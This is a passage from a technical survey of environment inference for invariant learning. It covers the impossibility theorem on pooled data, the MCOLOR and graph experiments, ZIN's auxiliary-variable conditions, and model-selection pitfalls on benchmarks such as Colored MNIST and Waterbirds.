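Suppose the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time at test. A model that predicts from shape is then right 75% of the time if shape is invariant and 10% if colour is. A model that predicts from colour is right 10% of the time if shape is invariant and 85% if colour is. Choosing between the two features at random gives an average accuracy of 42.5% if shape is invariant and 47.5% if colour is, both worse than guessing the label at random.

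### What the theorem rules out

Theorem 1 of Lin and colleagues extends the example to pooled distributions in general, under a mild condition. For any process that generates the data, another process generates the same distribution but has different invariant features, including some that were spurious in the original.

The proof exchanges the roles of the features. Applied to the coloured digits, with shape as the original invariant feature, it runs as follows:

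1. Draw a colour from its pooled distribution.
2. Draw the label from its pooled distribution given that colour. If the colour usually goes with label 1, this gives label 1 with probability 0.85.
3. Draw the shape from its pooled distribution given both the colour and the label.

By the definition of conditional probability, multiplying the three distributions gives back the original joint distribution. Colour now causes the label, so it counts as invariant. The proof does not divide the new process into environments, but in the example we can do so by letting the probability in step 3 vary around its average, as 0.8 and 0.7 do around 0.75. When there are several invariant features, the proof exchanges only one of them.

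Pooled data lack the information needed to identify the invariant features, and neither more examples nor a larger network can supply it. Under the theorem, a method can still succeed on a particular dataset if its built-in preference for one explanation happens to be right.

The proof also lets the new process use functions of any form. Restricting it to, for example, linear relations with a certain type of noise might rule out the alternative explanation, but that restriction would be an assumption about how the data arose.

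The theorem also does not cover data that contain more than separate pairs of inputs and labels. For instance, DynaInfer uses the fact that all observations in a trajectory share an environment, and ZIN, Lin and colleagues' method, uses auxiliary variables such as time or place. Even environment labels are not always enough to identify the invariant features, as the example of the background in the cat and dog photographs showed.

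### The test on MCOLOR

Lin and colleagues used the second process to build MCOLOR, a dataset of coloured digits in which colour is invariant and shape is spurious. Its pooled training data have the same distribution of shape, colour and label as those of Colored MNIST. In the test data, shape matches the label 10% of the time. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Colored MNIST: training | Colored MNIST: test | MCOLOR: training | MCOLOR: test |
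|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4 | 14.5 | 86.3 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | 72.5 | 67.2 | 74.0 | 17.8 |
| Learning from Failure | 76.7 | 21.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| IRM with environment labels | 71.4 | 66.4 | 84.9 | 84.7 |
| ERM on the invariant feature only | 75.2 | 72.1 | 85.0 | 85.0 |

EIIL collapses on MCOLOR because of how it divides the data. In the training sets of both Colored MNIST and MCOLOR, colour predicts the label better than shape does, so the ERM reference model relies on colour and EIIL separates the images by whether colour matches the label. IRM then keeps shape in both cases, even though the invariant feature in MCOLOR is colour.

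ERM, EIIL and Learning from Failure each have nearly the same training accuracy on both datasets, which suggests that each method learned much the same rule both times. The test accuracies are consistent with this. A model that uses only shape should score 75% on one test and 10% on the other, for a total of 85 points, and EIIL scores 85.0. A model that uses only colour should total 95 points, and ERM scores 94.6 and Learning from Failure 95.4.

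IRM's total is 151.1. No single rule based on shape and colour could total more than 115, and reaching 115 would require the odd strategy of predicting the opposite whenever the two features agree. IRM can exceed this limit because the environment labels identify the dataset.

Pezeshki and colleagues made the same comparison for XRM followed by GroupDRO and added two versions in which shape is the better predictor. The first two rows of the table share one pooled distribution, and the last two share another.

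| Invariant feature | Shape matches label (pooled) | Colour matches label (pooled) | ERM | XRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% |
| Colour | 75% | 85% | 85% | 57% |
| Shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% |
| Colour | 85% | 75% | 75% | 40% |

XRM treats the easily learned feature, here colour, as spurious. It therefore does better than ERM when shape is invariant and worse when colour is invariant, regardless of which feature predicts the label better.

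However, ERM totals 122 and 142 points and XRM totals 128 and 122, all above the limit of 115 that applies to each pair of rows. The runs must have differed in something besides the pooled training distribution, perhaps the validation data used to choose the models.

### The same problem in graphs

*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) gives a version of the argument for graphs made of two pieces. The invariant piece matches the label equally often in every environment, while how often the spurious piece matches it varies between environments.

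In their example, the invariant piece matches the label 80% of the time in both environments, while the spurious piece matches it 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Each piece matches the label 80% of the time in the pooled data, so swapping their roles would leave that data unchanged. The label causes both pieces in this example, whereas the invariant feature causes the label in Lin and colleagues' example. The impossibility therefore does not depend on the direction of cause and effect.

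Generating new environments from the pooled data does not solve the problem. GREA, an existing method, attaches the supposedly spurious piece of one graph to the supposedly invariant piece of another and keeps the latter's label. If GREA has the two pieces the wrong way round, the truly invariant piece matches the label only by chance in the new graphs, while the spurious piece matches it as often as before, so the new data reinforce the error.

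Chen and colleagues tested several methods on graphs with three classes, where guessing gives 33% accuracy. In the test data, the spurious piece carries no information about the label. The table's column headings give the strengths of the invariant and spurious correlations in training, and its entries are test accuracies in per cent.

| Method | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.7 and 0.9 |
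|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.3 | 75.7 | 51.4 | 42.7 |
| ERM with subgraph selection | 83.8 | 83.1 | 53.4 | 38.3 |
| MoleOOD | 49.9 | 49.9 | 38.5 | 34.8 |
| GIL | 83.5 | 82.7 | 51.8 | 40.1 |
| GALA | 84.3 | 83.7 | 76.4 | 72.5 |

MoleOOD, which infers environments for molecules, does worse than ERM in all four settings. GIL does worse than ERM only in the fourth. But GIL uses a network that selects a subgraph, and ERM with such a network matches or beats GIL in the first three settings, so GIL's lead over plain ERM in those settings probably comes from the network rather than the inferred environments. On six drug-discovery datasets, MoleOOD does worse than plain ERM on five, and GIL does worse on four.

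### GALA and its assumptions

GALA, the method Chen and colleagues propose, starts with an assistant model trained by ERM. It separates the graphs that the assistant classifies correctly from those it misclassifies. A second network then learns to identify the subgraph that graphs with the same label share across the two sets.

Suppose the label depends on whether a graph contains a house or a cycle, and most houses appear with a grid and most cycles with a hexagon. An assistant model that has learned to rely on the grid and the hexagon classifies a house with a grid correctly and a house with a hexagon incorrectly. These two graphs have only the house in common, so a second network that keeps what they share will keep the house.

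Chen and colleagues justify the method with two assumptions. **Variation sufficiency** requires that every spurious piece's relation to the label differ between at least two training environments. **Variation consistency** requires that the invariant and spurious pieces never be equally strongly related to the label. This is meant to ensure that the same piece is the stronger predictor in every environment, which excludes the example with 80% against 90% and 70%.

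Both processes in the counterexample of Lin and colleagues satisfy variation consistency, so this condition does not resolve the counterexample, despite claims that it does. If shape is invariant, colour is the stronger predictor in both environments (80% and 90%, against 75% for shape). If colour is invariant, it is again the stronger predictor in both (85%, against 80% and 70% for shape). The two processes produce identical pooled data, so no algorithm can identify the invariant feature correctly in both cases from those data alone.

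GALA's guarantee therefore has to rely on the theorem's third condition. For a given label, the spurious pieces in the correctly classified graphs must be unrelated to those in the misclassified ones. This assumes that the assistant model's mistakes expose the spurious piece. If the assistant model relied only on the invariant piece, it would misclassify the graphs that lack the usual invariant piece for their label, and the two sets would share the spurious piece instead. Chen and colleagues expect the assistant model to learn both pieces when the invariant one is stronger.

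GALA still did well in all four settings, and validation data may be part of the reason. Chen and colleagues choose the assistant and the penalty weight using a validation set in which the spurious correlation is weaker than in training. On a graph version of Colored MNIST, GALA reached 68.9% and ERM 21.6%, but there the validation set has the same reversed colour correlation as the test set. Such data can show which explanation is correct. The other methods had the same validation data, so GALA's lead over them is real, but its success does not contradict the impossibility result. On the six drug-discovery datasets, its average lead over ERM was about two points.

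### What each method assumes

Every method that infers environments from inputs and labels needs a rule, often implicit, for deciding which feature to treat as spurious. The table states each method's rule and gives a case in which it fails.

| Method | Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| EIIL | The reference model, usually trained by ERM, relies on the spurious feature | MCOLOR, or Colored MNIST with little label noise |
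| Learning from Failure, JTT | Networks learn the spurious feature first | Data in which the invariant feature is learned first |
| XRM | The spurious feature is easier to learn | MCOLOR |
| HRM, KerHRM | The spurious feature's relation to the label varies more between clusters | Clusters that follow whether the invariant feature matches a noisy label |
| EDNIL | The invariant model has already learned something invariant | An invariant model that starts out relying on the spurious feature |
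| GALA | The assistant's mistakes expose the spurious piece | An assistant that relies on the invariant piece |

These assumptions can conflict. When shape predicts better than colour but colour is easier to learn, EIIL with a fully trained reference model tends to discard shape, while XRM tends to discard colour. At most one of the assumptions can be right for such a dataset, and we can't tell which from the pooled data.

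ERM favors some features over others as well, because it keeps whatever predicts best. This is why it outperforms environment inference on MCOLOR, so choosing not to infer environments also relies on an assumption about how the data arose.

EIIL carries another risk because it can give every example its own environment probability. Lin and colleagues prove that such unrestricted assignments can encode the labels and so reproduce the harmful split by label.

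### When the assumptions are reasonable

Pezeshki and colleagues accept the impossibility result but defend XRM's assumption, arguing that the features networks learn fastest are often shortcuts and that more complex patterns are more likely to be invariant. XRM's results on Waterbirds and CelebA support this. However, researchers use these datasets because ordinary networks rely on a simple spurious feature in them, so the results cannot show how often the assumption holds elsewhere.

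Chen and colleagues draw on knowledge of chemistry to argue that, because of how the data are collected, the stronger predictor is unlikely to switch between a functional group (a small set of atoms with characteristic behaviour) and the molecule's larger scaffold. Such an argument can support an assumption that cannot be tested with the data. Lin and colleagues ask researchers to state such assumptions openly in future work.

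Inferred environments are hard to check directly because, as Pezeshki and colleagues note, the obvious test requires already knowing the invariant feature. That test is whether the label is independent of the environment given that feature.

*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022) derives label balance and falsity exposure as necessary conditions for inferred groups. Falsity exposure means that no spurious correlation stays the same across the groups. Checking label balance requires only the label proportions, and EIIL's split of MCOLOR passes because both parts contain the two labels equally often. It fails falsity exposure because shape matches the label 75% of the time in both parts, but only someone who knows that shape is spurious can detect this failure.

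Zhou and colleagues propose a measure of how diverse a set of environments is. For each feature, they take the difference between its highest and lowest correlation with the label across environments, and the score is the median of these differences. With shape and colour as the two features, the original environments of Colored MNIST score 0.1 and EIIL's split scores 1. But MCOLOR gives the same two scores, so a high score shows that the environments differ but not that the right feature varies.

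Pezeshki and colleagues used XRM to split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with no environment labels, into two environments. One contained planes in blue skies and deer in green landscapes, and the other contained less typical pictures. A person who looks at the examples can see that the background separates the environments, but the knowledge that a plane is still a plane against a grey sky comes from outside the dataset.

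A small labelled sample from a new environment can also show whether shape or colour is the invariant feature. If the new environment is like the test sets above, 20 images are enough to tell Colored MNIST from MCOLOR. In Colored MNIST, about 15 labels would match shape and 2 would match colour, while in MCOLOR about 2 would match shape and 17 would match colour. If the new environment resembles the old ones, it takes several hundred images to detect that colour matches the label 90% of the time instead of 85%.

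## Using side information to infer environments

Photographs often come with a time and place, and medical records with a date. These auxiliary variables can supply information that pooled inputs and labels lack, though they do not identify the environment an example came from. ZIN, Lin and colleagues' method, infers environments from these variables alone.

### The ZIN objective

Let Z be the auxiliary variables. A small neural network ρ maps each example's Z to K nonnegative weights that sum to 1, which are the example's shares in the K environments. The network does not receive the example's input or label.

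Write R(ω, Φ) for the average loss of a classifier ω on top of the representation Φ. Rₖ(ω, Φ) is the same average after multiplying each example's loss by its weight for environment k. ZIN solves

min over ω, Φ of max over ρ, ω₁, …, ω_K of R(ω, Φ) + λ Σₖ [ Rₖ(ω, Φ) − Rₖ(ωₖ, Φ) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss. Each bracket measures how much the loss in environment k falls when a classifier ωₖ, trained for that environment, replaces the shared classifier ω. The network ρ is trained to find the division that maximizes the total of these reductions. The representation is trained to minimize that total, and it can bring it to zero only by dropping features whose relation to the label differs between the environments.

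Because the weights of each example add up to 1, the losses Rₖ(ω, Φ) add up to R(ω, Φ). With cross-entropy, ideal classifiers and each example wholly in one environment, the objective for a given Φ is therefore

H(Y | Φ(X)) + λ · max over ρ of [ H(Y | Φ(X)) − H(Y | Φ(X), ρ(Z)) ]

The bracketed term is the information that the environment adds about the label once Φ(X) is known. It is zero for every member of the invariance set.

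Z can help with the coloured digits, where pooled data alone are not enough to determine whether shape or colour is invariant. Suppose Z is the date of each image, and the two environments are the first and second halves of the collection period. The table gives the loss, the largest gain from dividing by date, and the resulting objective with λ = 30.

| Features kept | Loss | Gain if shape is invariant | Gain if colour is invariant | Objective if shape is invariant | Objective if colour is invariant |
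|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.562 | 0 | 0.0067 | 0.562 | 0.763 |
| Colour | 0.423 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.722 | 0.423 |
| Both | 0.354 | 0.0085 | 0.0039 | 0.611 | 0.472 |
| None | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The losses are the same under both explanations, but the gains differ, and the objective is lowest for the correct feature each time. The gains are small, so λ has to be large. If shape is invariant and λ is below about 24, the objective is lowest when both features are kept.

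This min–max problem is hard to solve, so Lin and colleagues train a simpler version. It replaces the gain with the squared gradient of each environment's loss with respect to the shared classifier, much like the IRMv1 penalty. They first train the model by ERM and optimise ρ to find the division with the largest penalty. They then fix ρ and train the model with the penalty. Lin and colleagues criticise EIIL because its two stages do not allow joint optimisation, but their own version also uses an ERM model to find the environments and then freezes them. The main practical difference from EIIL is that ZIN's division can depend only on Z.

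### Two conditions on the auxiliary variables

Let Φ* be the invariant features, which for Lin and colleagues are the direct causes of the label. ZIN's guarantee rests on two conditions.

1. For every ρ, H(Y | Φ*, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | Φ*). To someone who knows the invariant features, no division based on Z gives further information about the label.
2. For every spurious feature ψ, some ρ gives H(Y | ψ) − H(Y | ψ, ρ(Z)) ≥ C, where C is a positive constant. At least one division based on Z must expose each spurious feature as unstable.

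The proof that these conditions are sufficient applies to feature masks and requires further assumptions about the data. Every feature must lower the loss by at least γ when the learner adds it to others. Other features also must not hide the instability of a spurious feature ψ, so any mask containing ψ must have at least a fraction δ of the gain that ψ has on its own.

A mask that includes a spurious feature has a penalty of at least λδC. No mask can reduce the ordinary loss by more than H(Y), so a large enough λ makes any mask with a spurious feature worse than Φ*. A mask that contains only some of the invariant features avoids the penalty, but its loss is at least γ higher than that of Φ*. The objective is therefore lowest at Φ*. For the coloured digits with invariant shape, this argument gives a λ of about 81, although 24 is enough. λ cannot be arbitrarily large, because it also multiplies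 the errors of classifiers that are not quite optimal.

The assumption about hidden instability fails when the invariant features determine the label perfectly, as the bird does in Waterbirds. No environment-specific classifier can then improve on the shared one, so including the background in the mask incurs no penalty. Lin and colleagues expect most real labels to contain some noise.

They also prove that both conditions are necessary for ZIN. If Condition 1 fails, some division makes the invariant features look unstable, and with a large λ another mask achieves a lower objective value. If Condition 2 fails for a spurious feature, that feature is never penalized, and adding it to Φ* lowers the loss. The second argument assumes that two features that are each stable across a division are also stable together. The clerks' stamp from the discussion of HRM violates this assumption, because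 it is uninformative on its own at both sources but unstable in combination with the animal. ZIN could therefore reject the stamp even though it violates Condition 2.

A further result covers linear representations of mixed inputs and requires the same kind of diversity as the theory of IRM. ZIN has no guarantee for neural networks in general.

### Assignments that can encode the label

Condition 1 fails if ρ can reproduce the label. If each label has its own environment, the environment-specific classifiers are always right, whatever the representation, and the gain equals H(Y | Φ(X)). The objective becomes (1 + λ) · H(Y | Φ(X)), which ranks representations as ERM does.

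In Corollary 1, Lin and colleagues list three kinds of assignment that violate Condition 1 in this way: those that encode the label, those that encode the input and label together, and those that can treat every example separately. They classify EIIL as the third kind, because Creager and colleagues optimise a separate probability for each example. The corollary does not show that EIIL's search will produce an assignment that encodes the label, and EIIL's original objective does not always reward one.

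It is less clear whether the corollary applies to HRM, which it does not mention. HRM has only one mapping from features to label per environment, so it cannot freely assign every example to an environment. But two constant mappings are enough to encode a binary label. If one always predicts 0, the other always predicts 1 and σ is 0.2, nearly every example goes to the environment whose mapping predicts its label, so HRM's assignments can violate Condition 1.

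The proof that ZIN then fails does not apply to HRM, because HRM chooses its division by likelihood instead of maximising the invariance penalty. ZIN's guarantee thus does not cover HRM, but the corollary does not prove that HRM must fail.

### Which variables qualify

Testing Condition 1 directly would require knowing the invariant features, so the user has to justify it from how the data were generated. Z can influence the invariant features or the spurious ones, but it must be related to the label only through the invariant features. The time, place and temperature of a photograph often meet this condition because they affect which animals and backgrounds appear, but not which label is right for a given animal.

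A variable does not qualify if it is a direct cause or direct effect of the label. For example, the year of a hospital visit is unsuitable if the diagnostic criteria changed over the period, because the year then affects the label directly. Lin and colleagues recommend using as many qualifying variables as possible, because each may reveal more spurious features.

They tested these rules in a simulation where the spurious correlation varies along one spatial coordinate, r₂, but not along the other, r₁. The invariant feature agrees with the label 80% of the time. Accuracies are percentages, and the worst accuracy is the lowest across four test environments.

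| Input to ρ | Condition it violates | Mean accuracy | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ and r₂ | none | 78.8 | 77.3 |
| r₂ | none | 78.8 | 77.2 |
| r₁ | Condition 2 | 56.3 | 16.8 |
| Model inputs | Condition 1 | 59.9 | 26.0 |
| Model inputs and label | Condition 1 | 71.1 | 58.9 |

An uninformative coordinate does little harm, since ERM scores almost the same as the third row (56.2% and 16.6%). The model inputs are a bad choice for Z because they include an effect of the label. When Z contains both the inputs and the label, ZIN's results almost equal EIIL's 71.0% and 58.7%. This is consistent with the similarity between the two training procedures and suggests that the restriction to Z accounts for most of ZIN's advantage here.

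*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes a partial check for environments built from records such as batch numbers. It measures how much information the environment carries about the label, and how much of that an ordinary model's predictions account for. If little remains, the environment is probably linked to the label through the inputs. This is weaker than Condition 1, because the inputs include spurious features. The paper also requires at least one feature to carry a minimum amount of information about the environment. The date in the coloured digits example is a good auxiliary variable, but it would fail this requirement because shape and colour are each unrelated to it.

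Some datasets have no suitable side information. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) assumes that environment labels are unavailable because clinical datasets often lack reliable or relevant metadata.

### A simulation with time as the auxiliary variable

In Lin and colleagues' main simulation, an invariant feature agrees with the label 90% of the time. A spurious feature follows the label with probability 0.999 in the first half of the period and 0.7 in the second. In the four test environments, this probability ranges from 0.999 to 0.1.

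Lai and Wang (2024) repeated the experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, which proposes a rival method. Their hardest test environment lowers the probability to 0.001.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Worst accuracy | Worst accuracy in the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZIN | 87.5 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| IRM with environment labels | 87.6 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| ERM | 75.4 | 57.3 | 58.8 |
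| EIIL | 38.4 | 16.8 | 18.2 |
| HRM | 50.0 | 50.0 | 59.8 |

In the repeat, ZIN again matches IRM without the environment labels, and EIIL again fails. In this setting, the spurious feature agrees with the label 85% of the time on average, less often than the invariant feature does, so EIIL's reference model probably relies partly on the invariant feature. When the invariant feature agrees with the label only 80% of the time, EIIL's worst accuracy is 49.2%, above ERM's 25.8%.

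HRM's 50% is no better than guessing, and Lin and colleagues say that HRM does not seem to learn a useful model. Lai and Wang found that it performs about as well as ERM, so the 50% probably reflects a failed training setup. But neither result shows a benefit from HRM's environments.

ZIN performs worse when the environments are similar. With spurious probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9 and an invariant strength of 80%, its worst accuracy is 64.7%, and IRM with environment labels reaches only 65.3%.

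In a spatial version with four blocks, two with a spurious probability of 0.999 and two with 0.7, ZIN even beats IRM. Its worst accuracy is 87.2%, compared with 82.2% for IRM with all four blocks as environments. ZIN merges blocks that have the same probability, and Lin and colleagues suspect that treating them as separate environments makes IRM less effective.

### Finding auxiliary variables among the inputs

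In ZIN, someone has to choose Z. *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduces TIVA, which is meant to find Z automatically by searching for inputs that are independent of the label. TIVA then uses those inputs to infer environments with ZIN's objective.

Under two assumptions about the causal graph, any input that is independent of the label satisfies Condition 1. The first, the Markov property, implies that the label is independent of every variable it does not influence once its direct causes are known. The second, faithfulness, rules out influences that cancel exactly. If an input is independent of the label, faithfulness implies that the label does not influence it. The Markov property then implies that the input adds no information about the label once the invariant features are known, as Condition 1 requires. The input must still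 satisfy Condition 2 by exposing every spurious feature.

Faithfulness also lets TIVA avoid the impossibility theorem. Suppose the season of a photograph affects the background but is unrelated to the label. If the background caused the label, the season would affect the label too, unless a second influence cancelled that effect. Faithfulness rules out processes with this kind of cancellation, which the theorem permits.

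But exact cancellation can occur, particularly when classes are balanced. If there are as many cats as dogs, the clerks' stamp is independent of the label even though the label influences it. Suppose 90% of the pictures come from the source where clerks stamp matching labels. The animal then agrees with the label in 96% of stamped pictures and 25% of unstamped pictures. Dividing the pictures by stamp would make the invariant feature look unstable.

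For tabular data, Tan and colleagues train a predictor with the same soft gates as HRM, then reverse the gates to select the inputs the predictor does not need. This only approximates independence from the label because, as with HRM's mask, training may drop a near-copy of a useful input, which then goes into Z despite being strongly related to the label. For images, a second version trains an encoder whose output must help reconstruct the image without revealing the label.

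Pure noise is also independent of the label. In the time simulation, the gates selected a noise input, but the network that assigns environments did not use it. When noise was the only candidate, worst accuracy fell to 55.0%, about the same as ERM. With time among the inputs, the gated version reached 79.6%, compared with 85.4% for ZIN. The gap was much larger in the hardest setting, where the gated version's worst accuracy was 34.8% and ZIN's was 64.7%.

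### House prices, faces and land cover

Lin and colleagues and Tan and colleagues used the same three real datasets.

- **House prices.** The models train on houses built up to 1950 and predict the prices of later ones, relative to other houses of the same age. ZIN's auxiliary variable is the year of construction.
- **CelebA.** The task is to recognise smiling, with gender as the spurious feature. ZIN uses up to seven other attributes, such as "young" and "eyeglasses".
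- **Land cover.** The models classify satellite data from outside Africa and then from Africa. ZIN uses latitude and longitude.

The table gives the original results and those of Lai and Wang, whose setups differ slightly. For the original TIVA results, it shows the better of the two versions.

| Measure | ERM | ZIN | TIVA | ERM, repeat | ZIN, repeat | TIVA, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
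| House prices, mean squared error | 0.476 | 0.334 | 0.305 | 0.441 | 0.429 | 0.442 |
| CelebA, worst accuracy (%) | 47.6 | 67.3 | 60.3 | 62.1 | 76.2 | 61.6 |
| Land cover, accuracy in Africa (%) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 68.3 | 61.5 | 62.2 | 52.0 |

The CelebA gain is ZIN's most robust result on real data. ZIN's worst accuracy rose from 47.6% with one auxiliary attribute to 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven, while IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%. Lin and colleagues cite the increase as support for using more auxiliary variables. However, one of the seven attributes is "high cheekbones", which annotators may notice more readily when a person smiles. That attribute could then be an effect of the label, so the experiment does not cleanly test the conditions.

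ZIN's advantage on house prices nearly disappears in the repeat, where its error also varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.199). Lin and colleagues also gave EIIL and HRM the year of construction as an extra input. They report that this made both methods worse, but HRM's mean error fell from 0.462 to 0.422, while its worst error rose slightly.

The choice of Z mattered on land cover. With six climate variables instead of location, ZIN's accuracy in Africa was 62.5%, below EIIL's 64.8%. Climate affects what grows in a place, so it can carry information about the label beyond the invariant features, and Lin and colleagues attribute the weaker result to this. Adding the climate variables as inputs to an ERM model raised its accuracy slightly outside Africa but lowered it from 58.3% to 54.8% in Africa. In the repeat, the lead of ZIN with location over ERM shrank from 7.8 points to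 0.7, which is less than the variation between runs.

The repeat did not reproduce TIVA's gains over ERM on any of the three datasets, and TIVA did much worse than ERM on land cover.

### Using time without dividing it

Time is continuous, and cutting it into environments discards the order of events. Very short periods also contain too few examples. In *Continuous Invariance Learning*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) divided the 50,000 images of Colored MNIST into 1,024 environments, and IRMv1's test accuracy fell to 50.4%, about the same as guessing.

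Their alternative leaves the data undivided and turns the prediction around. One network predicts the time t from Φ(X), and another predicts it from Φ(X) and the label. The penalty is the difference between their squared errors:

E[(t − h(Φ(X)))²] − E[(t − g(Φ(X), Y))²]

If Φ(X) is invariant, the label adds no information about the time beyond what Φ(X) gives, and the penalty is zero. In the dated version of the coloured digits with invariant shape, an image whose colour matches its label has a 53% chance of coming from the later half, and any other image has a 33% chance, so the label helps predict the time even when the colour is known. The chance is 50% whether or not the shape matches the label. These estimates pool all the examples of a class, so they remain accurate even if every image has its own date.

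This method reached 67.2% in the 1,024-environment experiment. The house-price task was to predict whether a house costs more than the average for its year of construction. On houses built after 1950, the method's accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 73.9% for ERM and 75.4% for the best alternative. Lin, Zhou and colleagues did not compare it with ZIN.

The squared-error penalty detects only changes in the average time. If colour matched the label more often in the middle of the period and less often at both ends by equal amounts, matching and non-matching images would have the same average date, and the penalty would miss the change. ZIN could still detect it by putting the middle of the period in one environment and both ends in the other.

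## Model selection and comparisons between methods

All these methods leave choices to the user, such as the weight λ of the invariance penalty, the number of environments K, or how long to train a reference model. Users usually try several values and keep the one with the highest accuracy on held-out validation data. In invariant learning this often selects the wrong model, because the held-out data contain the same spurious correlation as the training data.

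### Why average accuracy favours the biased model

In the pooled data of Colored MNIST, a model that uses only colour is right 85% of the time, and one that uses only shape 75%. Average validation accuracy therefore favours colour, and within a single method it favours the weakest invariance penalty. The KerHRM paper reports training accuracies of 84.5% for ERM, 77.7% for EIIL and 65.4% for KerHRM. The ranking reverses on the test data, where the accuracies are 10.6%, 54.2% and 64.8% respectively.

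Selecting a model by average validation accuracy can also fail when the exceptions are rare. Suppose 95% of the validation pictures show a bird on its usual background. A model that is right on all of these and wrong on the rest has an average accuracy of 95%. A model that is right 90% of the time in every group has an average of 90%, so selecting by average accuracy favors the first model, even though its worst-group accuracy is zero.

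Group labels on the validation data solve this problem, since the user can then select for worst-group accuracy directly. Group information can also enter model selection unnoticed. The Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds, so a model that uses only the background gets 50% accuracy on it. Selecting models by their average accuracy on that set therefore still relies on someone having known that the background was spurious.

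Environment labels are not always enough to select an invariant model. For IRM, Liu and colleagues chose the settings with the highest minimum accuracy over two validation environments. On standard Colored MNIST, this rule would select a model that predicts from colour, with a minimum of 80%, over one that predicts from shape, with a minimum of 75%. In their version, which has 20% label noise, the two models tie at 80%.

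Choosing settings on the test data is an improper way to select a model, because the same data is then used to evaluate it. Liu and colleagues say that the original IRM experiments did this. Creager and colleagues reused settings that earlier work had found for IRM and GroupDRO, and they call the resulting scores optimistic.

### How the ranking changes

Pezeshki and colleagues collected published results obtained with and without group-labelled validation data. The table shows worst-group accuracy (%) averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, the three datasets for which they report results for every method shown.

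| Method | Group-labelled validation | No group labels |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.6 | 62.9 |
| Learning from Failure | 75.1 | 61.8 |
| EIIL | 75.5 | 57.0 |
| JTT | 80.1 | 61.5 |
| BAM | – | 80.0 |
| XRM | – | 83.1 |

EIIL scores 13 points higher than ERM with group labels but 6 points lower without them. JTT and Learning from Failure also fall slightly below ERM without group labels. XRM keeps its accuracy without the labels because it chooses its settings by counting label flips and infers groups for the validation data as well as the training data.

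The exact figures are uncertain because published scores for the same method can differ widely. Without group labels, Learning from Failure scores 75.0% on Waterbirds in this comparison but 44.1% in the JTT paper.

Model selection can matter as much as the training method. On CivilComments, Pezeshki and colleagues raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 67.2% to 74.0% just by using group labels to choose its settings. GroupDRO, which also used the labels in training, reached 73.8%.

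A user who has group-labelled validation data can also train on them. In a comparison by Matymov and colleagues, retraining only the last layer of an ordinary network on such data gave 91.2% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, against 86.7% for JTT. A method tuned on group labels ought to beat this retraining baseline.

### Why EIIL has such different scores on Colored MNIST

EIIL's published test accuracy on Colored MNIST ranges from 54.2% to 68.4%. The table compares four results with the best accuracy an invariant model could reach in each version of the dataset.

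| Experiment | Label noise | Best possible | EIIL | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creager and colleagues | 25% | 75 | 68.4 | 6.6 |
| The comparison with MCOLOR | 25% | 75 | 67.2 | 7.8 |
| Huang and colleagues | 20% | 80 | 63.1 | 16.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | 20% | 80 | 54.2 | 25.8 |

The top two results differ by no more than the variation between runs. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) reports a similar result, with 68.0% for EIIL and 67.5% for IRM with the original environments.

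Lower label noise makes the task easier for a model that uses shape, but harder for EIIL. It shrinks colour's lead over shape in the pooled data from ten points to five, so the ERM reference model is more likely to use some shape too. Creager and colleagues found that EIIL matched IRM only when the noise was above 20%, which puts the last two experiments at the boundary. This probably explains much of the ten-point increase in the shortfall from their result to that of Huang and colleagues, who chose settings on a random tenth of the training data.

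The remaining nine-point gap is between two experiments with the same label noise, and one likely cause is sample size. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) reports 30,000 images per training environment and other papers use 25,000, but the KerHRM experiment used 2,500, or 5,000 in total. If EIIL divided those 5,000 images perfectly, the part where colour disagrees with the label would contain about 750, few enough for a large network to memorise.

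IRM's results in the same experiment support this explanation. With the recorded environments, IRM reached 46.8%, compared with 65.5% in Creager and colleagues' experiment. IRM does not infer environments, so the small sample and the selection rule must explain much of its drop. They probably lowered EIIL's result too.

The algorithm may also have differed. Liu and colleagues describe EIIL as optimising the model and the environments jointly, whereas the original method freezes the reference model before dividing the data. The four experiments changed several things at once, so these figures cannot show exactly how much each cause contributed.

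The KerHRM paper's description of its dataset could also mislead anyone repeating the experiment. It adds the label noise after choosing the colours, which would make colour agree with the final label only 71% of the time in training, so ERM would prefer shape. But ERM's reported accuracies of 84.5% in training and 10.6% at test fit the usual order, with the noise added first.

### Known groups and unseen environments

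Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and accuracy in a new hospital are different goals. In Waterbirds, giving more weight to the rare combinations of bird and background in the training data can solve most of the problem. A new hospital may have machines and patients unlike any in the training data, and reweighting cannot add examples of them.

Pezeshki and colleagues found that GroupDRO with XRM's groups beat ERM by 22 points on Waterbirds. Improvements are much smaller on DomainBed, where the test environment is missing from training. Averaged over four of the five datasets, accuracy was 68.5% for ERM, 69.5% for CORAL with XRM's environments and 69.8% for CORAL with human-labelled ones. On the fifth, DomainNet, the gap between ERM and human labels was far larger, at ten points.

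The ranking also depends on whether one averages accuracy over all test environments or considers only the hardest one. Mean accuracy in the hardest environment of each of the five datasets was 49.4% with XRM's environments, 49.3% with human labels and 46.7% for ERM. XRM matches human labels on this measure, but not in the average over all environments.

### DomainBed and later evidence

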